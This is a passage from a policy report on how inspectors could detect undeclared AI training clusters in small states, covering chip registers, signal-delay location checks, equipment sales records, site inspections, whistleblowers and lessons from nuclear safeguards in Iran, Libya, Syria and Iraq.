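Monitoring of new chips would begin during manufacture and continue until they were installed in a declared facility. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

The register leaves out groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s, and the draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor sales of such chips. Scher and colleagues expect few of these chips to remain unaccounted for once the larger groups are on the register. But 438 groups of 16 H100s would contain as many chips as the small example cluster, so inspectors would need to know roughly how many such groups there were.

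Scher and colleagues would check governments' declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. National authorities would see the complete records, while international inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, which seems likely for the example country. The method assumes that sellers keep honest records, and inspectors would need records from server makers including Super Micro, whose co-founder faces smuggling charges.

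Inspectors could test a register by checking a random sample of its chips. Baker and colleagues propose verifying the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their working lives, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. If 100,000 of 30 million registered chips were missing, a random sample of 900 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 7,000 were missing, the sample would have to be about 12,800 for the same chance.

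These samples are small enough to be practical, but the results could be hard to interpret. If clerical errors affected 1% of the entries, a sample of 12,800 would turn up about 128 chips that weren't where the register placed them. On average, only three more would come from the hidden cluster, and investigators would have to follow up every discrepancy to find them. Sampling also tests only the chips on the register, so it can't reveal chips that nobody entered.

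### Chips sold before an agreement

For chips already in use, the register would have to start from old sales records. These show the first buyer, who may have resold the chips, moved them abroad or thrown them away. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023 alone. They think inspectors could perhaps still establish the location and owner of many older chips, but they describe these chips as a challenge.

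In a report first dated November 2024, Scher and Thiergart recommended that the United States closely track resales of H100s throughout 2025. Every year without such tracking adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to trace through invoices.

Old chips should become less important as they wear out. Scher and colleagues say that accelerators typically last only a few years. If so, a register that covered all new production would gradually include most of the world's working chips. It would be least complete just after the agreement began, when inspectors would first have to decide whether the example country's declaration was true.

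### Locating a chip by signal delay

Some of this work could be done remotely. A server at a known location sends a random number to an accelerator, which signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, and returns it. The server checks the signature and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the accelerator is within about 200 kilometers by cable.

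Indirect cable routes and network equipment delay the reply, so the chip is usually nearer than the calculated limit. Extra delay can't make the chip seem nearer than it is, provided that the reply comes from the right chip. When several servers measure the delay, each limit defines a circle around its server, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. A circle with that radius would cover about 3% of the example country. This is precise enough to show that a chip is in the right country unless it is near a border. For example, the Malaysian data centers around Johor Bahru are across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a delay check might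 not show which side a chip was on.

If someone extracted a chip's private key, another device could answer the checks in its place, and the chip itself could be anywhere. H100s have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in security features made by Intel and AMD. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so software updates can't fix them. Replacing 4 million H100s instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

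Scher and Thiergart estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. They think a separate security processor, sealed into a tamper-proof case with the accelerator, could be ready in one to two years, and that manufacturing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Fitting it requires access to each chip, so it couldn't be added to chips that nobody had found.

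Even perfectly secure delay checks couldn't find a hidden cluster directly, because its chips wouldn't respond, and neither do chips that are switched off, broken or disconnected from the internet. The checks help by confirming that other chips are elsewhere, which increases the "located" entry in the account. If 1% of the world's chips didn't respond on a typical day, 300,000 would still be unlocated.

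Baker and colleagues describe another approach, in which accelerators would slow down unless they regularly received a digital license from the verifier. A hidden cluster would soon become useless, even if the verifier didn't know where its chips were. The approach would also depend on much more secure hardware, and it wouldn't affect older chips without the feature.

### What companies and Congress had done by late 2026

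The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported accelerators. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose delay checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. An audit on a known date mainly shows where the chips were on that date, and Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require random or short-notice audits.

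The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures, though they put nothing in writing.

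In November 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill, which it reliably passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not released the text or voted on it, so the Chip Security Act was not law in early December, and its final form was uncertain.

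If the bill passes in the committee's form, it will only partly help with the example country. It covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would probably not affect a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner. Its purpose is also narrower than a global register's. The mechanism has to show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", and the example country might not be one.

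Nvidia moved faster than Congress, announcing software in December 2025 that lets data center customers track the location of their GPUs. Nvidia said the software contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). It also described the software as opt-in, but has since reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

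On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators. The tool combines signal delay with other server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date.

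Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, that would be about 1% of the assumed world stock. The new requirement should increase the number, but it applies to neoclouds, so it wouldn't cover accelerators that a ministry or ordinary company owned for its own use. It also wouldn't cover Huawei's chips.

According to a report relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia also requires neoclouds to disclose their customers and each customer's capacity needs before they receive an allocation of chips. For a data center in a low-capability state, that list could name a foreign tenant that the host government doesn't know about. But inspectors would need a legal right to see the list, since Nvidia collects it for its own purposes.

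### Should inspectors track chips or search for sites?

Scher and Thiergart argue that verification should rely mainly on tracking chips and use searches for secret data centers as support. First, they expect training methods that need little communication between sites to make small sites dangerous, because 20 clusters of 5,000 chips could do the work of one cluster of 100,000. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, too little to stand out, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have capacities above 10 MW and could hold such a cluster. Second, most data centers don't do AI work, so inspecting them all would be wasteful and would intrude on sensitive government sites. Third, so few plants make accelerators that governments can monitor the supply.

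Baker and colleagues also list chip tracking among the main ways to rule out hidden clusters, and treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements. Chip tracking would still work if a developer split a training run across many small clusters, because the chips would be unaccounted for no matter how their owner arranged them.

Scher and colleagues rate methods by the size of cluster they can help verify internationally, and their ratings also favor supply-chain tracking for small clusters. A dash means they don't consider the method useful at that size.

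| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Location tracking by firmware | – | – | – | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |

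These are rough judgments, and some are hard to reconcile. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as only "somewhat useful" to national authorities, who would have fuller records than the international inspectors. A top rating at 16 chips also seems too generous, because the accounting would have to be almost perfect to reveal so few chips.

Scher and Thiergart were thinking mainly of the United States and China, and their case is weaker for the example country. It has few data centers, so inspectors could visit them all with little wasted effort. The large cluster would also stand out in electricity data and probably in satellite images. A site search could therefore provide good evidence against such a cluster long before a worldwide account had reduced the number of unaccounted-for chips below 100,000. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that searching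 for data centers may work for clusters of more than 50,000 chips.

Their argument holds up better for the small cluster. Satellites and electricity data both become unreliable at around 10 MW, and a cluster of 5,000 chips would be even harder to find. Chip tracking could eventually cover clusters of that size, but only after a register had tracked new chips for several years and most older ones had worn out. At the start of an agreement, neither approach alone would rule out the small cluster.

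The two approaches have independent weaknesses, since a site search is affected by the building's size and power supply, and a chip account by lost records and smuggling. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both, but for low-capability states the site search deserves more weight than they give it.

### What other equipment makers could report

A data center also needs transformers, cooling equipment and network switches, and their makers keep sales records too. Baker and colleagues briefly mention that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers. To be useful to inspectors, a supplier's report would have to include the equipment's capacity, the buyer and the delivery address.

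The table gives estimates of the equipment the example clusters would need, based on plausible sizes for each kind. The switch figures are for a network that has one port per accelerator and lets all the chips communicate at full speed.

| Equipment | Small cluster | Large cluster | Other common buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers, 100 MVA each | none, as smaller ones would do | 2, plus any spare | Utilities, smelters, large mines |
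| Diesel generators, 2.5 MW each | 4 | 60 | Hospitals, mines, factories |
| Chillers, 1.5 MW of cooling each | 7 | 100 | Hotels, hospitals, shopping centers |
| Fast network switches, 128 ports each | about 165 | about 3,900 | Other large data centers |

Large power transformers could give early warning of the large cluster. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and a country as small as the example buys few. Inspectors could ask the main makers for every delivery to that country over several years, then check where each one went. The small cluster would use transformers of a kind many factories have, so the same request would produce a long list of innocent buyers.

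Generators and chillers are less informative. Sixty large generators going to one address would stand out in the example country, but four would not. Distributors and secondhand dealers also sell them, so the maker may not know the final address. An operator might do without full backup power, since a training run can resume from its last saved state after an outage. Liquid-cooling equipment would be a more specific sign, because most ordinary servers are cooled by air. But so are some H100 servers, so the absence of liquid cooling wouldn't rule out a cluster.

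Network switches are probably the most useful of these items for finding the small cluster. Few organizations in a low-capability state would need 165 switches that each connect 128 accelerators at full speed. A telephone company or an ordinary data center might buy some, but inspectors could visit each buyer and see what the switches were connected to. Switch sales records would also help check the chip account, since someone who obtained accelerators through smugglers might still buy the switches openly. Nvidia is also a major supplier of these switches, so other makers' records would be a more independent check.

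## How would inspectors follow up a suspicion?

Suppose a commercial satellite image of the example country shows a new building of 5,000 square meters, with its own substation and enough chillers for about 10 MW of equipment. The building could house the small example cluster or an ordinary business. To find out, inspectors would normally take another image, then question the government, then check records and finally visit, because each step tends to be more intrusive than the one before.

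### Images, questions and records

Inspectors can get a new satellite image cheaply and without anyone's permission. It may show whether the fans are turning, whether trucks use the loading bays and how many cars park outside. Thermal images from warm and cold nights would also help distinguish a training cluster from a cold store, because accelerators in training give off about the same heat in any weather, while a cold store's refrigeration gives off less when the air outside is cold.

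Inspectors would then question the government. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to answer another member's request for clarification within ten days. For nuclear declarations, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allows 30 days. Inspectors should ask for details they can check, such as the owner, the tenants, the equipment and the electricity account.

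The utility should have a connection request and monthly bills for the building. A constant load of 10 MW would appear on the bills as about 7,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Company and land registers may name the owner, and equipment makers abroad can report what they delivered. If the government calls the building a frozen-fish warehouse, there should also be food safety permits, refrigerated trucks and fish sales.

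If inspectors waited ten days for an answer, spent a week checking records and needed five more days to get inside, they would enter 22 days after raising the matter, which is more than half the length of the small cluster's 41-day run. They could save a week by checking records while they waited for the answer.

Baker and colleagues propose a similar escalation for ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification to a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At a single suspect building, inspectors could easily confirm the shutdown by watching the load on its substation. But a shutdown would be expensive for an innocent owner, so it makes sense only when other evidence is already strong.

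### What else could the building be?

The table lists the likeliest innocent explanations and what would distinguish each from a training cluster.

| Explanation | Evidence from outside | Evidence inside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center | Usually less cooling for its size; many customers; load grows as they move in | Mostly servers without accelerators |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Often simple fans instead of chillers; may shut down when power is scarce | Small single-purpose machines with little networking between them |
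| Cold store | Loading docks, refrigerated trucks, load that varies with the weather | Cold rooms and goods |
| Factory | Deliveries, products, many workers, often a shift pattern | Production machinery |

The suspect building's size alone would nearly rule out a cold store. At a plausible 60 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter per year, a cold store averaging 10 MW would have a volume of about 1.5 million cubic meters. If it were 20 meters tall, it would cover 73,000 square meters, almost 15 times the area of the suspect building. A plant that also freezes large amounts of fresh food could use more power in less space, but it would need steady truck traffic.

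A cryptocurrency mine is harder to distinguish from outside. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can check the results of mining quickly and with near-certainty, without repeating the work. An owner could therefore show that its mining matches its electricity use. But the results prove only that someone did the calculations, not that they were done on the machines in that building, so inspectors would still want to see the machines.

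An ordinary data center is the hardest case because it may contain some accelerators for legitimate work such as weather forecasting. If the agreement requires states to declare every cluster above a certain size, inspectors don't have to determine what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much computing power a state owns can also be checked without knowing how it is used. Finding 7,000 connected accelerators in a country that has declared nothing would be enough to establish a violation.

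### What a visit can settle in hours

Inspectors inside the building could tell within minutes whether it was a cold store or factory. A cryptocurrency mine would take little longer to recognize, since mining machines look quite different from AI servers. To identify accelerators, inspectors would read the labels on a few servers or have the operator open them.

Counting takes longer but is manageable. The small cluster's 875 eight-chip servers would fill about 220 racks at four to a rack. A pair of inspectors spending one minute on each rack could count the servers in under four hours. The large cluster would have about 3,100 racks, so five pairs would need just over ten hours. If the owner objected to a full count, the inspectors could check a random sample of racks instead. If a tenth of the racks contained accelerators, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one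 of those racks.

Inspectors should also compare the equipment they see with the power supply. If the substation delivers 10 MW and the visible machines account for 4 MW, something else is using the other 6 MW. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a nuclear practice in which inspectors check a building's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

An empty hall would be harder to interpret, because the servers might not have arrived yet or might already have been removed. Nuclear inspectors can look for residue in such cases. According to the IAEA, its inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020, even though Iran had tried to sanitize the sites. Accelerators leave no such residue, but inspectors could tell from the racks, pipes and heavy cables what the hall could support. The serial numbers of any servers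 left behind could also help them trace the rest through sellers' records.

### Rules on notice, access and refusal

Two existing treaty systems let inspectors visit sites a state has not declared. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another member state. The IAEA can visit undeclared sites under a right called complementary access in states that have signed an Additional Protocol, which extends their ordinary nuclear inspection agreement. The table combines the timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* with the IAEA's 1997 model protocol, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a collection of documents on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

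| Rule | Challenge inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Who requests it | Any member state | The IAEA |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | Usually at least 24 hours; two or less for places at a site already under inspection |
| Deadline for entry | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | No separate deadline; visits take place in working hours |
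| Way to block it | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | No vote; a state unable to give access must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |

A challenge inspection can thus begin five days after the state receives notice. The state could not easily move either example cluster in that time, since even the small one's servers weigh about 114 tonnes. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can log, photograph and film traffic leaving the site, and check departing vehicles within agreed limits. But the state doesn't have to start logging traffic until 12 hours after the inspectors reach the country, and by then it may have known for 24 hours which site they want to see. An AI agreement could require the state to start logging as soon as it receives notice. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, which is ample time to count servers.

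No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that states should have requested one after the 2018 attack on Douma instead of launching airstrikes. States may be reluctant for political reasons, since requesting an inspection amounts to publicly accusing another government. The convention also warns members against unfounded requests, and a member that abuses the right to request inspections may have to pay some of the costs.

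Complementary access carries less stigma because the IAEA requests it as part of its normal work. The IAEA reports more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024, though that total includes routine inspections of declared sites. IAEA guidance acknowledges that the agency has seldom used its stronger tool, the special inspection. For low-capability states, a limited right that inspectors use regularly is probably worth more than a stronger one that governments are afraid to use.

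The nuclear rules would need one important change. At an undeclared location that the IAEA has chosen itself, inspectors must start with environmental samples, and may look around only if the samples don't settle the question. Dust samples wouldn't reveal a training cluster, so AI inspectors would need to enter and look around from the start. The model protocol normally gives the state a chance to explain before the IAEA requests access, but lets the IAEA skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. That exception would be useful for a cluster that might finish a training run within weeks.

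Formal access rights don't guarantee prompt entry. World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran agree on access to nuclear sites* reports that Iran agreed to open two locations only after "intensive bilateral consultations", and described the access as voluntary. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and that other states could presume a refusal indicates a more serious one. That presumption seems reasonable, but a government might also refuse in order to protect an unrelated military secret. An agreement can weaken that excuse by offering ways to protect such secrets.

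Both systems do this through managed access, which lets the state shield sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Chemical inspectors may find computers covered and logged off, or may have to choose a limited number of rooms at random. AI inspectors need to see the hardware but not the data or models on it, so they could accept blank screens, escorts and a ban on connecting anything to the machines, but not covers over the computers.

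National law also matters because a private company may own the building. The US Code requires the government to give the owner or occupant written notice of complementary access, and bars inspectors from seeing financial, personnel and research data unless the protocol requires access. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement could keep inspectors from seeing a lease that names a foreign tenant, so the agreement should list the records it covers.

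### Who would know about a hidden cluster?

Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers, finance and legal staff, AI researchers and the officials who gave the orders as possible sources. Utility engineers would know about the power connection. Most of these people wouldn't know they were helping to break an agreement, but they could still report what they saw. In the example country, a credible report of a hall full of densely cooled servers would justify a closer look.

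A small state may find such a project especially hard to keep secret because it lacks specialists. It would probably have to bring in foreign engineers to install the network and cooling, and they would eventually go home, where its police could not reach them. Visa records and job advertisements could also give inspectors leads. If 200 people knew enough to report the site and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 87%.

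A closed government could make those assumptions far too optimistic. It might vet and watch everyone involved, and fear of punishment could keep them all silent. If 30 people each have a 0.1% chance of reporting the cluster, the chance of any report falls to 3%. A foreign state could also supply its own loyal staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but a hidden cluster's researchers might all work remotely from outside the host country. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people AI development needs, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data center.

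Ordinary secure messaging may not protect a witness whose room or computer is under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send staff to an office secured by the verifier for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Inspectors could interview them there and notice inconsistencies even if nobody meant to disclose anything. The method works best for companies already known to develop AI. The example country has none, so the visits would have to cover people such as utility engineers, customs officers and data center staff.

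Rewards might persuade some of them to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million. The same percentages of the small cluster's $175 million worth of chips would be $17.5 million to $52.5 million. An AI agreement would need a fund to pay rewards, because there might be no fine to share. Large rewards also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation.

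### Bank records and national intelligence

Banks could provide evidence even if no whistleblower came forward. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing payments with customs data. As a precedent, they cite a bank's suspicious activity report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But if a foreign tenant bought the chips abroad, the example country's banks might see only local bills. The small cluster's electricity would cost about $9 million a year, and a bank in a small economy might notice a new foreign company paying that much.

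Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants without the host's consent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA relies partly on voluntary tips from national agencies to identify suspect sites, which it then investigates. Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to national agencies, because states would face new risks if an international body started spying on them. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones, but they would have to trust the claims of a foreign government that might be mistaken or have its own reasons for accusing the host. A site visit would give everyone evidence that doesn't depend on the original source.

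In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, using human sources, intercepted signals, satellite and infrared images, and accounting for the chip supply chain. The institute argues that technical checks on declared data centers work only if the other side has no large undeclared ones. It also expects that governments may want an agreement before better verification technology is ready, and intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the verification.

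The recommendation would help with low-capability states only if the agencies looked beyond the obvious rivals' own territory. The institute asks them to find out where "foreign competitors" have large amounts of computing power. The example country isn't a competitor, but a competitor's cluster there would fall within that task.

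## How well have hidden facilities been found before?

No one has yet had to search a country for an undeclared training cluster, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of hidden facility. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under international inspection. Several had limited industry and bought much of what they needed abroad, as a low-capability state with a hidden cluster would. Bhutan's state-run bitcoin mines are closer to a training cluster in hardware, though no agreement required Bhutan to declare them.

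A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium, which contains much more than the natural share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most enrichment plants need thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections for nuclear material.

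### Safeguards built around declared sites

According to Baker's review of nuclear safeguards, the standard agreement, in use since the 1970s, is meant to verify that the material at known facilities stays in peaceful use. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. It has no similar figure for secret facilities, because it has no comparably thorough way of looking for them. Some experts think the agreement's negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find such facilities and report them, but Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence.

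Nuclear safeguards have a very good record at declared facilities, where Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the standard safeguards failed to detect any of them. The safeguards also failed to detect weapons research in Yugoslavia and related purchases by South Korea.

Iraq came closest to a weapon. It had worked on enrichment since the early 1980s, while inspectors visited its declared sites. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, but dropped the plan when bombs from the American-led coalition destroyed other equipment it needed. Baker describes that destruction as accidental, so the coalition probably didn't know what it had hit. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA powers far beyond its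 usual ones to investigate the country's secret facilities. Inspectors looking for a data center couldn't count on a military defeat to give them similar powers.

The first inspections under standard safeguards in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, which suggested that it was hiding something elsewhere. The example country has declared no clusters, so inspectors would have no accounts to check for such a discrepancy.

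Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. None acquired a weapon as a member, though North Korea did so several years after announcing its withdrawal. All the programs that relied on secret facilities became known or ended before they produced a weapon. This record is reassuring about nuclear weapons, but it is due in large part to how long they take to develop.

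### Iran: a large site found early and workshops found late

Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz in 2001, according to Iran Watch. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) estimated that the two largest structures enclosed about 60,000 square meters. The large example cluster could occupy a hall of similar size. Iran later told the IAEA that the bigger plant would hold more than 50,000 centrifuges.

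An Iranian opposition group announced the Natanz site in August 2002 and often gets the credit for finding it. In *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2007) argues that American intelligence found it first. He cites press reports from December 2002 that US analysts had suspected for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant there. According to these reports, the analysts had used satellite images and information on Iran's purchases, and had given the IAEA the exact coordinates in mid-2002. The opposition group had described the site as a fuel production plant.

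American analysts therefore seem to have spotted Natanz within about a year of construction starting. A human source may have helped them. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which says that US intelligence had recruited a member of the supply network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. If so, the analysts knew before they saw the excavation that Iran was buying centrifuge technology. Inspectors looking at images of the example country might have no such warning.

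Getting inside took longer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003), the agency had scheduled a visit for October 2002 but didn't get there until February 21, 2003, about eight months after it received the coordinates. The small example cluster could have finished five of its 41-day runs in that time.

Iran may not have broken a rule by keeping quiet about Natanz. Its agreement required it to describe a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and the larger plant was still years from receiving any. In 1992 the IAEA had asked states to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran accepted this rule only in February 2003. An AI agreement would need the stricter rule from the start. Otherwise, inspectors might find a data center under construction and have no violation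 to report.

The smaller workshops that preceded Natanz stayed hidden much longer. Iran first told the IAEA that its centrifuge work had begun in 1997 and had relied on public information and simulations, without any uranium. The agency's experts thought the machines were too advanced for this to be possible. Samples from the smaller Natanz plant also contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which didn't fit Iran's declarations. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report on Iran, Iranian officials then admitted that the program had started in 1985. They had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, worked mainly at offices of the national atomic energy organization in Tehran, and moved in 1997 to the workshop of a firm called Kalaye Electric.

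The IAEA therefore took 18 years to learn when the program had begun. In 2003, Iran also acknowledged importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991. The supplier state had recently confirmed the shipment after repeated questions from the IAEA. Such confirmation works like mirror data, but in this case it came 12 years after the import.

### Libya and Syria: buying what they could not make

Libya's centrifuge program is probably the closest nuclear parallel to a cluster in a low-capability state, because nearly all of it came from abroad. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes its history. The program began in the early 1980s with a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in 1984. A Libyan official thought it too demanding for the country, but Libya later bought it. By 1997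 Libya had received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and after September 2000 it ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Khan's network obtained the equipment through suppliers in 13 countries.

In October 2003, Italy seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, but another container of parts on the same ship went unnoticed, according to the Arms Control Association. Libya itself disclosed its nuclear program that December, more than 20 years after the program began. Jon Wolfsthal, a nonproliferation specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, was disturbed that neither the IAEA nor, apparently, American intelligence had known about the purchases, Business Recorder reported. The seizure and Suskind's account suggest that intelligence agencies knew more than Wolfsthal thought, though perhaps only near the end of the program.

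Libya also did secret work at a site that inspectors visited. Between 1984 and 1990, it irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in its declared research reactor without reporting them. Inspectors could similarly miss a hidden cluster inside a data center they know well.

A lack of skill held Libya back for most of those years. It didn't get any centrifuge of Khan's design to work until October 2000, and the rotating parts for the 10,000 advanced machines never arrived. A cluster's owner would face fewer such obstacles, because accelerators arrive as finished products and foreign engineers can run them remotely. Missing parts would also matter less, because a cluster that lacks a tenth of its servers is only about a tenth slower, whereas a centrifuge can't work without its rotor.

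Syria's secret reactor was at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country. American officials said in 2008 that construction had begun in 2001. Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007, before the reactor started up. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA thought the reactor resembled a North Korean one with an electrical output of 5 MW. Baker notes that Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the site only after the bombing, so the international system didn't find it.

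Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. They also looked into Syria's purchases of pumping equipment, graphite and barite, a heavy mineral that shields against radiation. The IAEA (2010) judged that all of these could have supported building a reactor. Syria had said one purchase was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker reports that the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The trade records helped show what the building had been, but the IAEA knew where to look only because of a tip.

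The IAEA's investigation of a ruined building in Syria took almost three years. UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011) reports that Syria had stopped cooperating over the site in June 2008. In May 2011, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) assessed that the building was very likely a reactor. The IAEA (2012) still couldn't determine what three other suspect locations had been.

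### What the Additional Protocol changed

Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen safeguards through the Additional Protocol. Its rules on visits to undeclared places could serve as a model for an AI agreement. States that accept the protocol must also report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.

Kalaye Electric, an Iranian workshop that made centrifuge parts, was not a nuclear facility under Iran's standard safeguards agreement, so Iran didn't have to declare it. When the IAEA asked to visit and take samples, Iran replied that it didn't have to agree without an Additional Protocol in force. Inspectors saw part of the workshop in March 2003 and all of it in May, but couldn't take samples until August. By then the premises had changed considerably, and the IAEA warned that this might affect the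 results.

Wider reporting also makes violations easier to establish. If a state must declare its centrifuge workshops, an undeclared workshop is a violation even if inspectors never find the plant it supplies. An AI agreement could likewise require states to declare ordinary data centers above a few megawatts and warehouses that store accelerators.

The protocol did not give the IAEA its own means of finding secret sites. Baker identifies four states in which the agency investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special postwar powers. The agency's ordinary procedures did not produce the first lead in any of the four, although the protocol was not in force in most of them. The protocol mainly made tips more useful, because inspectors could follow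 them up without first having credible evidence of a violation.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol has had few real tests. According to Baker, Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons with a protocol in effect, and the IAEA did detect undeclared activities there. But one detection in one known case is compatible with a detection probability as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. The lack of other known attempts might mean that the protocol deters them or that it fails to detect them.

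The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a state has nothing to hide, and it does so only for states with a protocol. For 2004, it reported no sign of undeclared material or activities in 21 states and was still evaluating 37, while three others had turned out to have unreported activities. By 2021, Baker notes, 132 states had a protocol in force and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them (45%). An AI inspectorate might also have to report for years that it had found nothing suspicious in a country but could not yet rule out a hidden cluster.

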